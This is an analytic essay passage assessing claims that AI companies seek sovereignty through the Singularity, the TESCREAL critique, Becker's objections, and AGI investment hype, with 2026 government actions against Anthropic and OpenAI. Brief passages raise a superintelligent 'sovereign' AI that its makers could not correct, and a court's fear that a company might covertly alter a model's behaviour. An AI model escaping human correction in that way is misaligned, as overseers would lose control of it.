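The third idea comes from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party. In 1922 he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever can set aside the ordinary law in an emergency. Barkan uses the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's version of this definition. Davis thinks this version misses Schmitt's main point, which is that the exception is only a visible sign of "the monopoly over the last decision".

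Here Davis departs from Barkan, whose account stays within the law. Davis wants a sovereignty that goes beyond the law, and returns to an older definition of it, which Schmitt had argued against, as "the highest, legally independent, underived power". "Underived" means that nobody else granted the power.

The two accounts are hard to combine. A corporation exists because a state registers it, so its power comes from the state from the start. Davis expects technology to free corporations from this dependence, but Barkan's theory gives no reason to expect that. Elsewhere in the essay, Davis describes sovereignty as the whole network of power in which states and corporations compete, and no single institution could possess sovereignty in that sense. Showing that a corporation has power that does not come from a state would require finding one that successfully defied a state, while showing that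 corporations are gaining power within the network would only require finding that they make more of the important decisions.

### Whose purposes?

The first step is hard to deny, but it proves less than Davis needs. Pinch and Bijker found several groups with different purposes, and the people who build general AI have equally varied purposes. Some are curious, some fear a careless rival, and many work for the pay. The social construction of technology gives a good reason to look for all these purposes, whereas Davis looks for a single desire behind them.

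The second step is better supported. Kurzweil and Altman have both described AI this way. Someone who reads only their essays will learn little about who owns the companies or who can overrule their leaders.

But the same companies have to be more open when they sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its first public sale, describes voting rights on its cover. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The practical purpose here is openly Good's intelligence explosion, and the reason for pursuing it is commercial competition.

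### From a few men to an industry

That creates a problem for the third step, because Davis defines the Singularity as the merger of humans and machines. This fits Kurzweil's view much better than Good's or Vinge's. A wish to escape the body is nearly part of that definition, but the argument needs separate evidence of the wish if the Singularity means an intelligence explosion.

Davis also describes the merger as a way for people to "remain relevant" once general AI has surpassed them. That would be a reason to merge with general AI if it arrived, but not a reason to build it, since people would face no danger of becoming irrelevant without it.

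The evidence for the wish comes mostly from the public remarks and projects of a few men, chiefly Kurzweil, Thiel and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and some of it is wrong or out of date. Davis writes that Thiel had been investing in cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, through a company called Halcyon Molecular. Halcyon was developing a way to read DNA, and had closed in 2012. Davis also mentions Facebook's work on a kind of telepathy, adding in a note that corporate secrecy made the details impossible to verify fully. Facebook gave up its plan for a brain-reading headset in 2021, the year the essay appeared.

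There are better examples, such as Altman's place on a waiting list for brain preservation, but they also don't show whether the hope influences what the companies do.

Davis tries to widen the claim by drawing on the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, and suggests that the cultural obsession with AI expresses a collective desire for relief from the pains of bodily life. This may be true, but one could say the same about medicine or religion, so the desire is too general to explain why companies chose to build general AI.

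### Can a corporation want to live for ever?

The fourth step rests on Davis's question: if people use corporations to make property and profit permanent, why would the corporate form not also reproduce the human desire for immortality?

One answer is that a corporation has no fear of death. The law lets it outlive its members because its property and contracts would otherwise have to change hands whenever a member died. Universities and charities have the same privilege. In practice, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues calculated in 2015, half of all publicly traded American companies disappear within about ten years, most often because another company buys them or merges with them.

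Legal personhood matters more to the argument than long life. It lets a company own things, make contracts and sue, and American courts also give companies some constitutional rights. These rights give companies power, and Anthropic used them against the government in 2026.

### Effects and purposes

In the fifth step, Davis argues that the Singularity would be the most effective means of making corporate power universal. Even if this is right, it does not follow that anyone is pursuing the Singularity for that reason. Penicillin, for example, has helped several dictators stay in power longer, but nobody developed it for that purpose.

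An effect can sometimes help explain its cause if it keeps that cause going. For example, if investors preferred companies that promised superintelligence, those companies would grow and repeat the promise, whatever their founders wanted. This argument requires evidence about investors, but it doesn't depend on a hidden wish for immortality.

Davis's picture of the executive who merges with AI and rules for ever also has two gaps. First, when a shareholder dies, the shares pass to someone else. An upload could keep them only if a court accepted that it was the same person, which philosophers disagree about, or if the shareholder had found a legal way to leave them to it. Second, the upload would need a data centre, which has to be on somebody's territory and use somebody's power supply. The immortal executive would therefore depend on states at least as much as a mortal one does.

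The other gap concerns control. Bostrom uses "sovereign" for a type of AI system with an open-ended mandate to act in the world, and Davis treats the word as a sign that people have built sovereignty into AI from the start. But Bostrom worries that nobody, including the company that made it, could correct such a system. If Vinge was right about superhuman machines, a corporation that built one would soon lose its own sovereignty.

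### Barges and sea-steads

Davis also points to projects that might let companies operate outside any state's control. Google had unveiled barges that could support themselves in international waters for a couple of years at a time. Thiel favoured seasteading, which means building artificial islands outside any government's territory, and Larry Page was paying for research on privately owned city-states. For the claims about Thiel and Page, Davis cites a single page of Jonathan Taplin's book *Move Fast and Break Things*.

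The barge project turned out to be much less ambitious. In 2013 reporters noticed stacks of shipping containers on barges in San Francisco Bay and in the harbour of Portland, Maine. Google said it might use them as spaces where people could learn about new technology. A Californian agency told the company to move the San Francisco barge, which lacked a mooring permit, and the Coast Guard raised concerns about fire. The Portland barge went for scrap in 2014, and neither barge ever left for international waters.

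Thiel helped start the Seasteading Institute with half a million dollars in 2008, but in 2017 he told The New York Times that seasteads were not yet feasible to build. That year the institute signed an agreement with French Polynesia to study a floating settlement in one of its lagoons, but the government let it lapse after local people objected. In 2019 a couple tried living in a small floating home off Phuket, beyond Thailand's territorial waters. The Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, and the navy towed the home away.

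Private cities have made more progress on land. Próspera is a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, and its investors include a fund that Thiel has backed. It was created under a Honduran law that let such zones write many of their own rules. The Honduran Congress repealed that law in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera has taken Honduras to international arbitration, claiming about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of the country's annual GDP.

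This case is alarming in the way Barkan's theory would predict. A state granted the company its immunity, and the company is defending that immunity under a treaty between states. The company still depends on law, without which its claim would be worthless.

### What governments demanded in 2026

If AI companies had underived power, they could refuse a government order. The clearest test came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but complied, which it said required disabling both models for every customer.

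Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned AI developers that they might need a way to check their users' nationality, which would make the developers something like border officials.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it releases future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman accepted the idea of safety testing but complained about "the government picking the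 customers". By Schmitt's test, the government was the sovereign, because it made an exception to the ordinary freedom to sell software and decided when that exception would end.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a more complicated case. The company had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

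Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California relied on the First and Fifth Amendments in finding that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to a report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" and so stop it from doing authorized military work.

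The majority fears a kind of power that older suppliers rarely had. A company that trains an AI model can influence what the model will refuse to do, while a company that sells rifles can't control how they are used after the sale. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, objected to letting one company control the military's rules and policies. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, quote him and note that in late October it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

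Michael's complaint is close to Davis's, although he made it on behalf of the state. But the dispute doesn't fit Davis's expectation that corporate power will be "libertarian for the oligarchs, authoritarian for the rest of us", because the company used its legal rights to resist a government that wanted fewer limits on surveillance and weapons. Someone can approve of those limits and still think it strange that the public had to rely on a supplier to set them.

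The Pentagon made deals with other AI companies that, according to Toh and Mullins, appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. It could do this because it had several suppliers to choose from. A government would be in a much weaker position if only one company had a working general AI.

Companies and the military also cooperate out of public view. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Both the companies and the state took part in this failure of accountability.

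In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each company received fifty pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

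The agency's authority covers unfair and deceptive practices. It can act against a company that misleads customers about a model's safety, but this authority doesn't give it a general power to decide whether the company should build a more capable model.

### What the companies still decide

In 2026, American officials influenced who could use certain models, when companies released them and what the military could do with them. The officials' demands did not determine how fast the companies should develop general AI or whether they should let AI systems improve themselves. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. By early December, members of Congress had proposed such powers, but Congress had not approved them.

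The companies therefore make these decisions under their own governance arrangements, and Anthropic's are unusually elaborate. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. On other matters put to a shareholder vote, the seven co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes through a company they own.

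Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will run Anthropic indefinitely and that, with the employees' support, they can overrule the trust. He also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. People who will never buy a share or work there may be affected as much as any investor, but they have no vote.

Still, Mowshowitz writes that under these arrangements the trust will run Anthropic once enough of its founders have left. The founders have therefore already named their successor, unlike the executives Davis imagined, who would never have to hand over control to the next generation.

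### What survives of the thesis

Events in 2026 contradict the claim that corporations are becoming sovereign in Davis's strong sense, at least in the United States. The government can have two leading models switched off in an evening, so it still makes the final decision.

A weaker claim still holds, and it is closer to Barkan's view. A few companies decide how fast general AI develops and, most of the time, what it will refuse to do. They have this power because states register them, protect their rights, buy their products and have not passed laws to take over these decisions. When company leaders describe general AI as an inevitable stage of history, their decisions no longer look like choices, and people are less likely to ask who should be making them. All of this could be true even if no executive in the industry expected or wanted to live unusually long.

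This version can also be tested. If talk of inevitability protects the companies, legislators who believe general AI is inevitable should be less willing to limit its development than equally worried colleagues who think people could still choose not to build it.

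## Is it part of a wider ideology with roots in eugenics?

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a tradition descended from Anglo-American eugenics drives the race to build general AI. In their view, seven overlapping movements, including Singularitarianism, make up this tradition, whereas Davis attributes the push for general AI to a single desire.

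Both authors knew some of these movements firsthand. Torres had been a longtermist for years before turning against the idea, and Gebru had met effective altruists through her work on AI. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary with the same title as the paper, lists the evidence Torres and Gebru used: writings by leading figures in the pursuit of general AI, journalists' reports on who paid for what, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

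The acronym began as shorthand for lists of affiliations. In a public conversation, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that the draft kept stalling on these lists, because repeating them for every person made the paper unreadable. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists.

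### The seven movements

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits. |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and life can expand without limit, ideally through free markets. |
| Singularitarianism | Greater-than-human intelligence is desirable, and people should work towards it. |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | People and their machine descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. |
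| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better. The movement grew up around the website LessWrong, and many members think AI is the most important thing to reason about. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited money and time. |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority. |

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top, because longtermism combines the other movements' themes into one view of what the future should be.

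The case for grouping these movements together rests partly on people who belong to several of them. Ben Goertzel wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* and co-edited the first book on artificial general intelligence, in 2007. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that he wanted "transhuman AGI", and that Shane Legg, later of DeepMind, had suggested the term AGI. Gebru says she expected only an indirect connection between general AI and these movements, and was surprised at how direct it was.

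Gebru and Torres also find a shared aim, a future in which digital or enhanced "posthumans" spread through space. Torres says that "doomers", who think AI will probably kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it quickly, mostly share this vision but disagree about how likely disaster is.

The movements also share a way of reasoning about large numbers. Bostrom has estimated that the universe could hold 10^58 digital lives. If so, an action that lowered the risk of extinction by one chance in 10^40 would save 10^18 lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Almost any sacrifice today looks small by comparison. Gebru remembers someone earnestly telling her, early in the movement, that even a minute chance of a murderous superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on.

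Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that people who worry about AI don't need astronomical numbers to justify their concern, because they mostly expect it within decades and consider the danger large. Philosophers in these movements treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid their conclusions. Brennan was writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but the point is easy to check. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent has an ordinary reason to worry, even if they care only about people alive today.

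### Julian Huxley

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists encouraged people they considered fit to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. California sterilised about 20,000 people between 1909 and 1979 under a programme that Nazi Germany used as a model.

Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. The second wave relies on technologies such as genetic engineering, which might change people within a single generation. Its defenders would leave the choice to individuals or parents. Some philosophers call it "liberal eugenics", though Torres suspects it would not stay liberal in practice.

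Julian Huxley connects transhumanism with eugenics. In 1946, as the first head of UNESCO, he accepted that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for years, but wanted the public to learn about the issues so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", he wrote that the human species can "transcend itself", and he plainly thought that controlling heredity was one way to do it. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

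This shows that an early version of transhumanism came from a committed eugenicist who saw the two projects as compatible, but not that later believers got their aims from him. Huxley's definition was "man remaining man, but transcending himself", whereas the Extropians hoped to stop being human. A closer precedent for that hope is *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), in which the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal imagined keeping brains alive in machines and linking them together. Neither Good's intelligence explosion nor Vinge's horizon depends on Huxley's ideas.

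An idea's descent from eugenicists also doesn't show that the idea is eugenic. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, but that doesn't make wildlife conservation a eugenic project. Galton developed the idea of statistical correlation partly to study heredity, and doctors can use it today to find the causes of cancer without sharing his politics.

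Evidence for a continuing connection therefore has to come from what later members believed and did, and there is some. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropian email list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in January 2023 and called the email disgusting. Gebru and Torres also point to leading figures who cite Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that linked race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring scheme under which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points.

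These examples are ugly and concern influential people and institutions, but we can't infer from them how common such views are. To find out, a researcher would have to compare members of these movements with other people of similar age, education and nationality, which Gebru and Torres did not do.

The word "intelligence" provides another link. In 2023 Microsoft researchers argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general AI, using a definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. The signatories defended mainstream IQ research, including its findings about differences between racial groups. The researchers borrowed only a description of intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn. Measuring those abilities in a machine doesn't require accepting anything about race, although people used to ranking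 minds on a single scale may find the rest of the tradition easier to accept.

### A eugenic aim without the family tree

Another version of the charge is based on what transhumanists want rather than on history. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) uses disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson's definition of eugenics as the attempt to rid society of characteristics that people consider disabilities. By this definition, a transhumanist who wants to use technology to eliminate disability is a eugenicist, even if they have never heard of Huxley.

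This argument is stronger than the one from descent because it is about something transhumanists openly say. But the definition groups together cases that many people would separate. A state that sterilises a deaf woman makes deafness rarer, in some sense, and so does a deaf woman who chooses an implant, but only the state has wronged anyone. The hard cases are in between, such as parents who select embryos in a society that offers disabled people little support. They are legally free to choose, but the lack of support pushes them to avoid having a disabled child.

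Brennan points out that many disabled people depend on technology, from ventilators to cheap daily pills, while Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. Taken literally, that proposal would harm the people whom the critique of eugenics is supposed to protect, though Torres may have meant only dangerous kinds of innovation.

### Testing a machine that is meant to do everything

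Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that has little to do with eugenics. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate systems with specific applications, but that nobody can properly test "undefined systems like 'AGI'" for safety.

Engineers normally begin by specifying what a device must do and under what conditions. A bridge, for example, must carry a certain load in a certain wind without swaying more than a set amount. Engineers can then test the device near those limits and say how likely it is to fail. General AI is supposed to handle any task for anyone, so nobody can list all the conditions to test, and a system that passes a thousand tests may still fail on a use nobody thought of.

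Meta's language model Galactica shows the difficulty on a small scale. In November 2022 the company advertised it as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Nobody could have tested a claim as open-ended as "and more". Users soon got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an account of the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

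Some people who take superintelligence seriously accept the premise. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a former research engineer writes that everyone at their old firm knew exactly what each part should measure, how often, and with how much error. The engineer then asks what an AI system with the abilities of Jeff Bezos should be doing at any given moment, and answers, "Nobody knows!"

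Gebru and Torres recommend building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead of general AI, while AI developers test for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, limit who can use a model, and monitor it after release. Hospitals take similar precautions with new surgeons, since no exam covers every operation. But they have long experience of how surgeons fail, and a surgeon can't be copied a million times overnight. The safety argument shows only that a company can't prove general AI safe by the methods that work for bridges, not that general AI must be unsafe. That would be enough to put the burden of proof on the company, even if every claim about Huxley were false.

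### "I've never in my life met a cosmist"

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh published one of the first long replies, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", in 2023. Hughes heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and previously ran the World Transhumanist Association. They called the bundle a left-wing conspiracy theory that joined philosophies with incompatible principles. They also argued that the acronym leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. They made the case again in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), a podcast episode on what is wrong with the acronym and what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

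Knowing that someone is a transhumanist tells us very little about their politics. Hughes, a transhumanist, wants governments to make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone, whereas the Extropians, who were also transhumanists, wanted governments to keep out of the way.

Calling the argument a "conspiracy theory" is unfair, though. Conspiracies are secret, and Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published books, public donations and people who say openly which movements they belong to. Their paper also describes a shared outlook more than a joint plan. The stronger part of the reply is that the movements have incompatible principles, and some of their members have also made this argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said of the charge that he was in league with cosmists, "I've never in my life met a cosmist."

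The widest disagreement is over whether to build general AI at all. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths and that those responsible for the delay are guilty of them. Gebru and Torres put both men in the bundle. Brennan accepts that the two have a good deal in common, including the beliefs that human minds are not unique and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both seem to a medieval peasant to be believers in liberal democracy. The comparison is fair, but a shared belief in liberal democracy does not explain why one party cut taxes, and the beliefs Yudkowsky and Andreessen share likewise do not explain their opposing positions on general AI.

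Use of the label has also broadened over time. In May 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote about how "rogue AI" might arise and cited Bostrom. Gebru responded that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, as People of Color in Tech (2023) reported. Bengio may be wrong about rogue AI, but a person can reach that worry by thinking about how machines learn. If sharing one conclusion with Bostrom is enough for membership, we would learn nothing new about worried researchers by finding that many of them belong to the bundle.

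*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) separates the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, much as people can all value justice while disagreeing about what it requires. The ideas that critics call TESCREAL belong to one conception, which makes strong claims about the place of general AI in history. People can reject that conception without rejecting the general concept of AI safety.

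### Influence and guilt

Critics of Gebru and Torres's paper often answer, rightly, that a belief's origins don't settle whether it is true. People can use arguments from origins against any view. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the rhetoric of TESCREAL's critics to twentieth-century Christian debates about determinism and the thousand-year reign of Christ. Even if that history is accurate, it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres.

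But the paper's central claim, which Jaiswal quotes, is that these ideologies "drive the AGI race even though not everyone associated" with that goal accepts them. A programmer at OpenAI may work towards a goal that Extropians helped to set without being a eugenicist or ever having heard of Extropianism. Torres's later reference article, *TESCREAL*, goes further and says that the race emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission of realizing utopia", which makes the ideologies its root cause.

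There is good evidence that forecasts and fears about superintelligence have influenced AI development, since believers in superintelligence founded and funded several of the leading laboratories. The paper's argument needs more support than this, because DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, also claims that discriminatory attitudes inherited from eugenics are widespread in the movement and result in systems that harm marginalised groups.

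The harms are real, but other causes are enough to explain them, as Gebru's own best-known experiment helps to show. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time, and about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time. Each program had a single well-defined task, and none was built out of a desire to create posthumans. The errors more likely came from unrepresentative photographs and companies that had not checked for them. Connecting such harms to eugenics would require evidence that laboratories pursuing general AI do worse than other companies with similar data and budgets.

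Scholars still use the framework. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies it to the AI safety movement and argues that the humanity the movement promises to save does not, in practice, include Black people. This can be true even if the movement has no roots in eugenics, because a movement whose members come mostly from one group may overlook everyone else's problems. Whose safety comes first is a good question to ask any of these organisations.

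### Becker's objection from physics

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025), but mainly by arguing that the future they want won't work. He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that treats every problem as one for technology to solve, is profitable, and promises to go beyond all limits, including death.

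Becker's strongest arguments are about space. Mars has almost no breathable air, its soil contains toxic salts, and its surface gets far more radiation than Earth's. He argues that Earth would remain a better place to live even after a large asteroid strike, so Mars would be poor insurance against such a disaster. He criticizes Jeff Bezos just as strongly for wanting humanity to expand into the solar system so that its energy use can keep growing.

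People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If this rose by 3 percent a year, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about 300 years, the whole output of the Sun in just over 1,000, and the output of every star in the galaxy in about 1,800. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so by then nobody could have reached most of those stars, even at the speed of light. Moving into space would allow a few more centuries of growth, but growth would still have to stop.

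None of this counts against superintelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at that power, and no known law makes that level the maximum. Whether the soil on Mars is poisonous has no bearing on whether AI can improve AI. Becker does doubt that present methods will lead to general AI and that exponential trends will last. But those are arguments about engineering, and AI's progress since his book came out has made the first harder to defend.

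He also complains that people use the promised future as an excuse not to deal with the present, as when technologists say that general AI will solve climate change. The science writer John Horgan made much the same complaint in a 2008 essay on the Singularity for IEEE Spectrum. Horgan argued that neuroscientists were nowhere near understanding how the brain encodes thought, and told scientists and engineers to work on the world's problems instead of "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

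Brennan's answer to Torres would also apply to Becker and Horgan. Most of the disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction within thirty years will worry more about AI than about the climate, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate. Given their beliefs, neither is neglecting the present. Brennan adds that concern for future people is also one of the main reasons to care about the climate, and that large effective altruist funders spend on global health as well as on AI. The charge of neglect fits better when a company uses the hope of a future solution to justify emissions now, because it is accepting certain emissions in exchange for an uncertain solution.

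### One movement or seven?

The bundle explains some things that Singularitarianism alone does not. The Singularitarians of 2000 were a small group with little money. Effective altruism brought in donors who had started with malaria nets and other help for the global poor, and longtermism gave them a moral argument for moving some of the money to AI. The shared background also explains why doomers and accelerationists can argue so easily with each other. In a 2023 essay about Altman's dismissal, the political scientist Henry Farrell compared OpenAI with Scientology and saw the dismissal as a story about strange beliefs as well as money. Those beliefs came from several of these movements.

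However, grouping the seven together hides the fact that their ideas arose at different times. R. U. Sirius, who edited a transhumanist magazine in the late 2000s, told Torres in an interview that transhumanists were not then talking about sacrificing living people for imaginary future ones, and Torres agreed. That idea belongs to longtermism, so one can't attribute it to transhumanism's beginnings.

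It also hides a difference that matters a great deal to Davis's argument. A person who hopes to escape death, such as Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, needs the singularity to come within their lifetime, while a longtermist mainly wants the future to go well, whoever lives in it. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that, from a utilitarian point of view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

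## What does the story do for investment and government?

Investors have put record sums into companies that promise superintelligence, even though they want returns sooner than a strict longtermist, who might accept a wait of ten million years. In September 2026, the United States government made "Super Intelligence" its official name for AI. To judge whether the Singularity story serves particular groups, we need to know how much it contributed to the investment and the government's choice of name.

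### How a promise can help to make itself true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour of failure can make a sound bank fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank runs out. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Sociologists who study expectations have found that promises about technology gradually turn into requirements. Harro van Lente's 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, described how this happens. Engineers say that a technology is coming. Funders and officials who believe them set money aside for it and then expect results, and researchers move to where the money is. Even rivals who doubt the promise may join in, because they would be in trouble if it came true without them.

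Moore's law, the usual example, began as a forecast, but the chip industry later built its shared plans around it. A company making lenses for chip factories then knew what to deliver and by when, and the chipmakers could plan on getting it.

Money can't make an impossible technology work, though. Theranos raised about $700 million by promising to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and the tests still failed. Widespread belief in general AI will probably bring it sooner if it is possible, but will only increase the money lost if it isn't.

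### One funding round

In spring 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from investors led by SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) calls it the largest funding round that any private technology start-up had raised, and says its explicit purpose was to fund AGI research.

The investors valued OpenAI at roughly 80 times its 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion, so they were paying for what it might become. Masayoshi Son, whose company promised $30 billion of the total, had told SoftBank's shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. SoftBank later sold its whole stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.8 billion to help pay for its AI investments.

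The round also put pressure on officials. SoftBank could cut its investment to $20 billion unless OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have fought that change in court, but they knew a fight might cost OpenAI billions. They allowed the change in October, with conditions, and SoftBank paid the rest in December. OpenAI could then buy more computing power and hire more people, which made better models more likely and the next promise easier to believe. By the end of July 2026, Amazon had invested $50 billion for about 5 percent of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. That price valued OpenAI at about $1 trillion.

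This fits van Lente's account well, but an investor didn't need to believe in superintelligence to buy the shares. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when the round began, and OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025.

Safe Superintelligence is a better test, because it had no customers. Ilya Sutskever co-founded the company after leaving OpenAI, and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Its investors can't have been paying for present demand, but some of them may have been betting on Sutskever. A few months later his former colleague Mira Murati also raised $2 billion, at a valuation of $12 billion, for a company with no product. Her company promised more customisable AI and said much less about superintelligence. The promise of superintelligence may have raised the valuation of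 Sutskever's company, but two companies are too few to tell.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts "deep hype", defined as "a long-term, overpromissory dynamic that constructs visions of civilisational transformation". The promises are so vague and so far in the future that hardly anyone can check them now. People therefore stay interested and keep investing for much longer than they do with an ordinary gadget, where the hype fades once the product disappoints them.

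The paper sorts the vagueness about AGI into nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Each lets people imagine what they like, so a general could see AGI as a weapon and a doctor could see it as a cure. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts this with insulin, which has such a definite use that a failed promise about it is hard to recover from, whereas a company that promises AGI can change its product without giving up the promise.

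Belsunces Gonçalves calls the imagined AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an invention that people don't recognise as one because it comes with the authority of science. Venture capitalists are an ideal audience for this fiction because they make most of their money from a few enormous successes. If a company has a 2 percent chance of becoming a hundred times more valuable and will otherwise fail, an investor still doubles the money on average. So a big enough promise can raise billions from people who think it probably won't come true.

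The evidence is mainly public statements by people who lead or promote the work. OpenAI claimed that AGI could help "elevate humanity", yet Altman has also said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". The first statement would appeal to investors, and the second would reassure worried officials. But the paper does not show which statements investors relied on, or whether they would have invested less without them.

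It is also not careful enough about dates for an argument about timing. It dates an open letter calling for a pause in AI training to six days after Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, but the letter came out in March. It also describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, but Shane Legg's forecast of 2028, which it quotes, had not changed in more than a decade, and Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have since named dates close to 2028.

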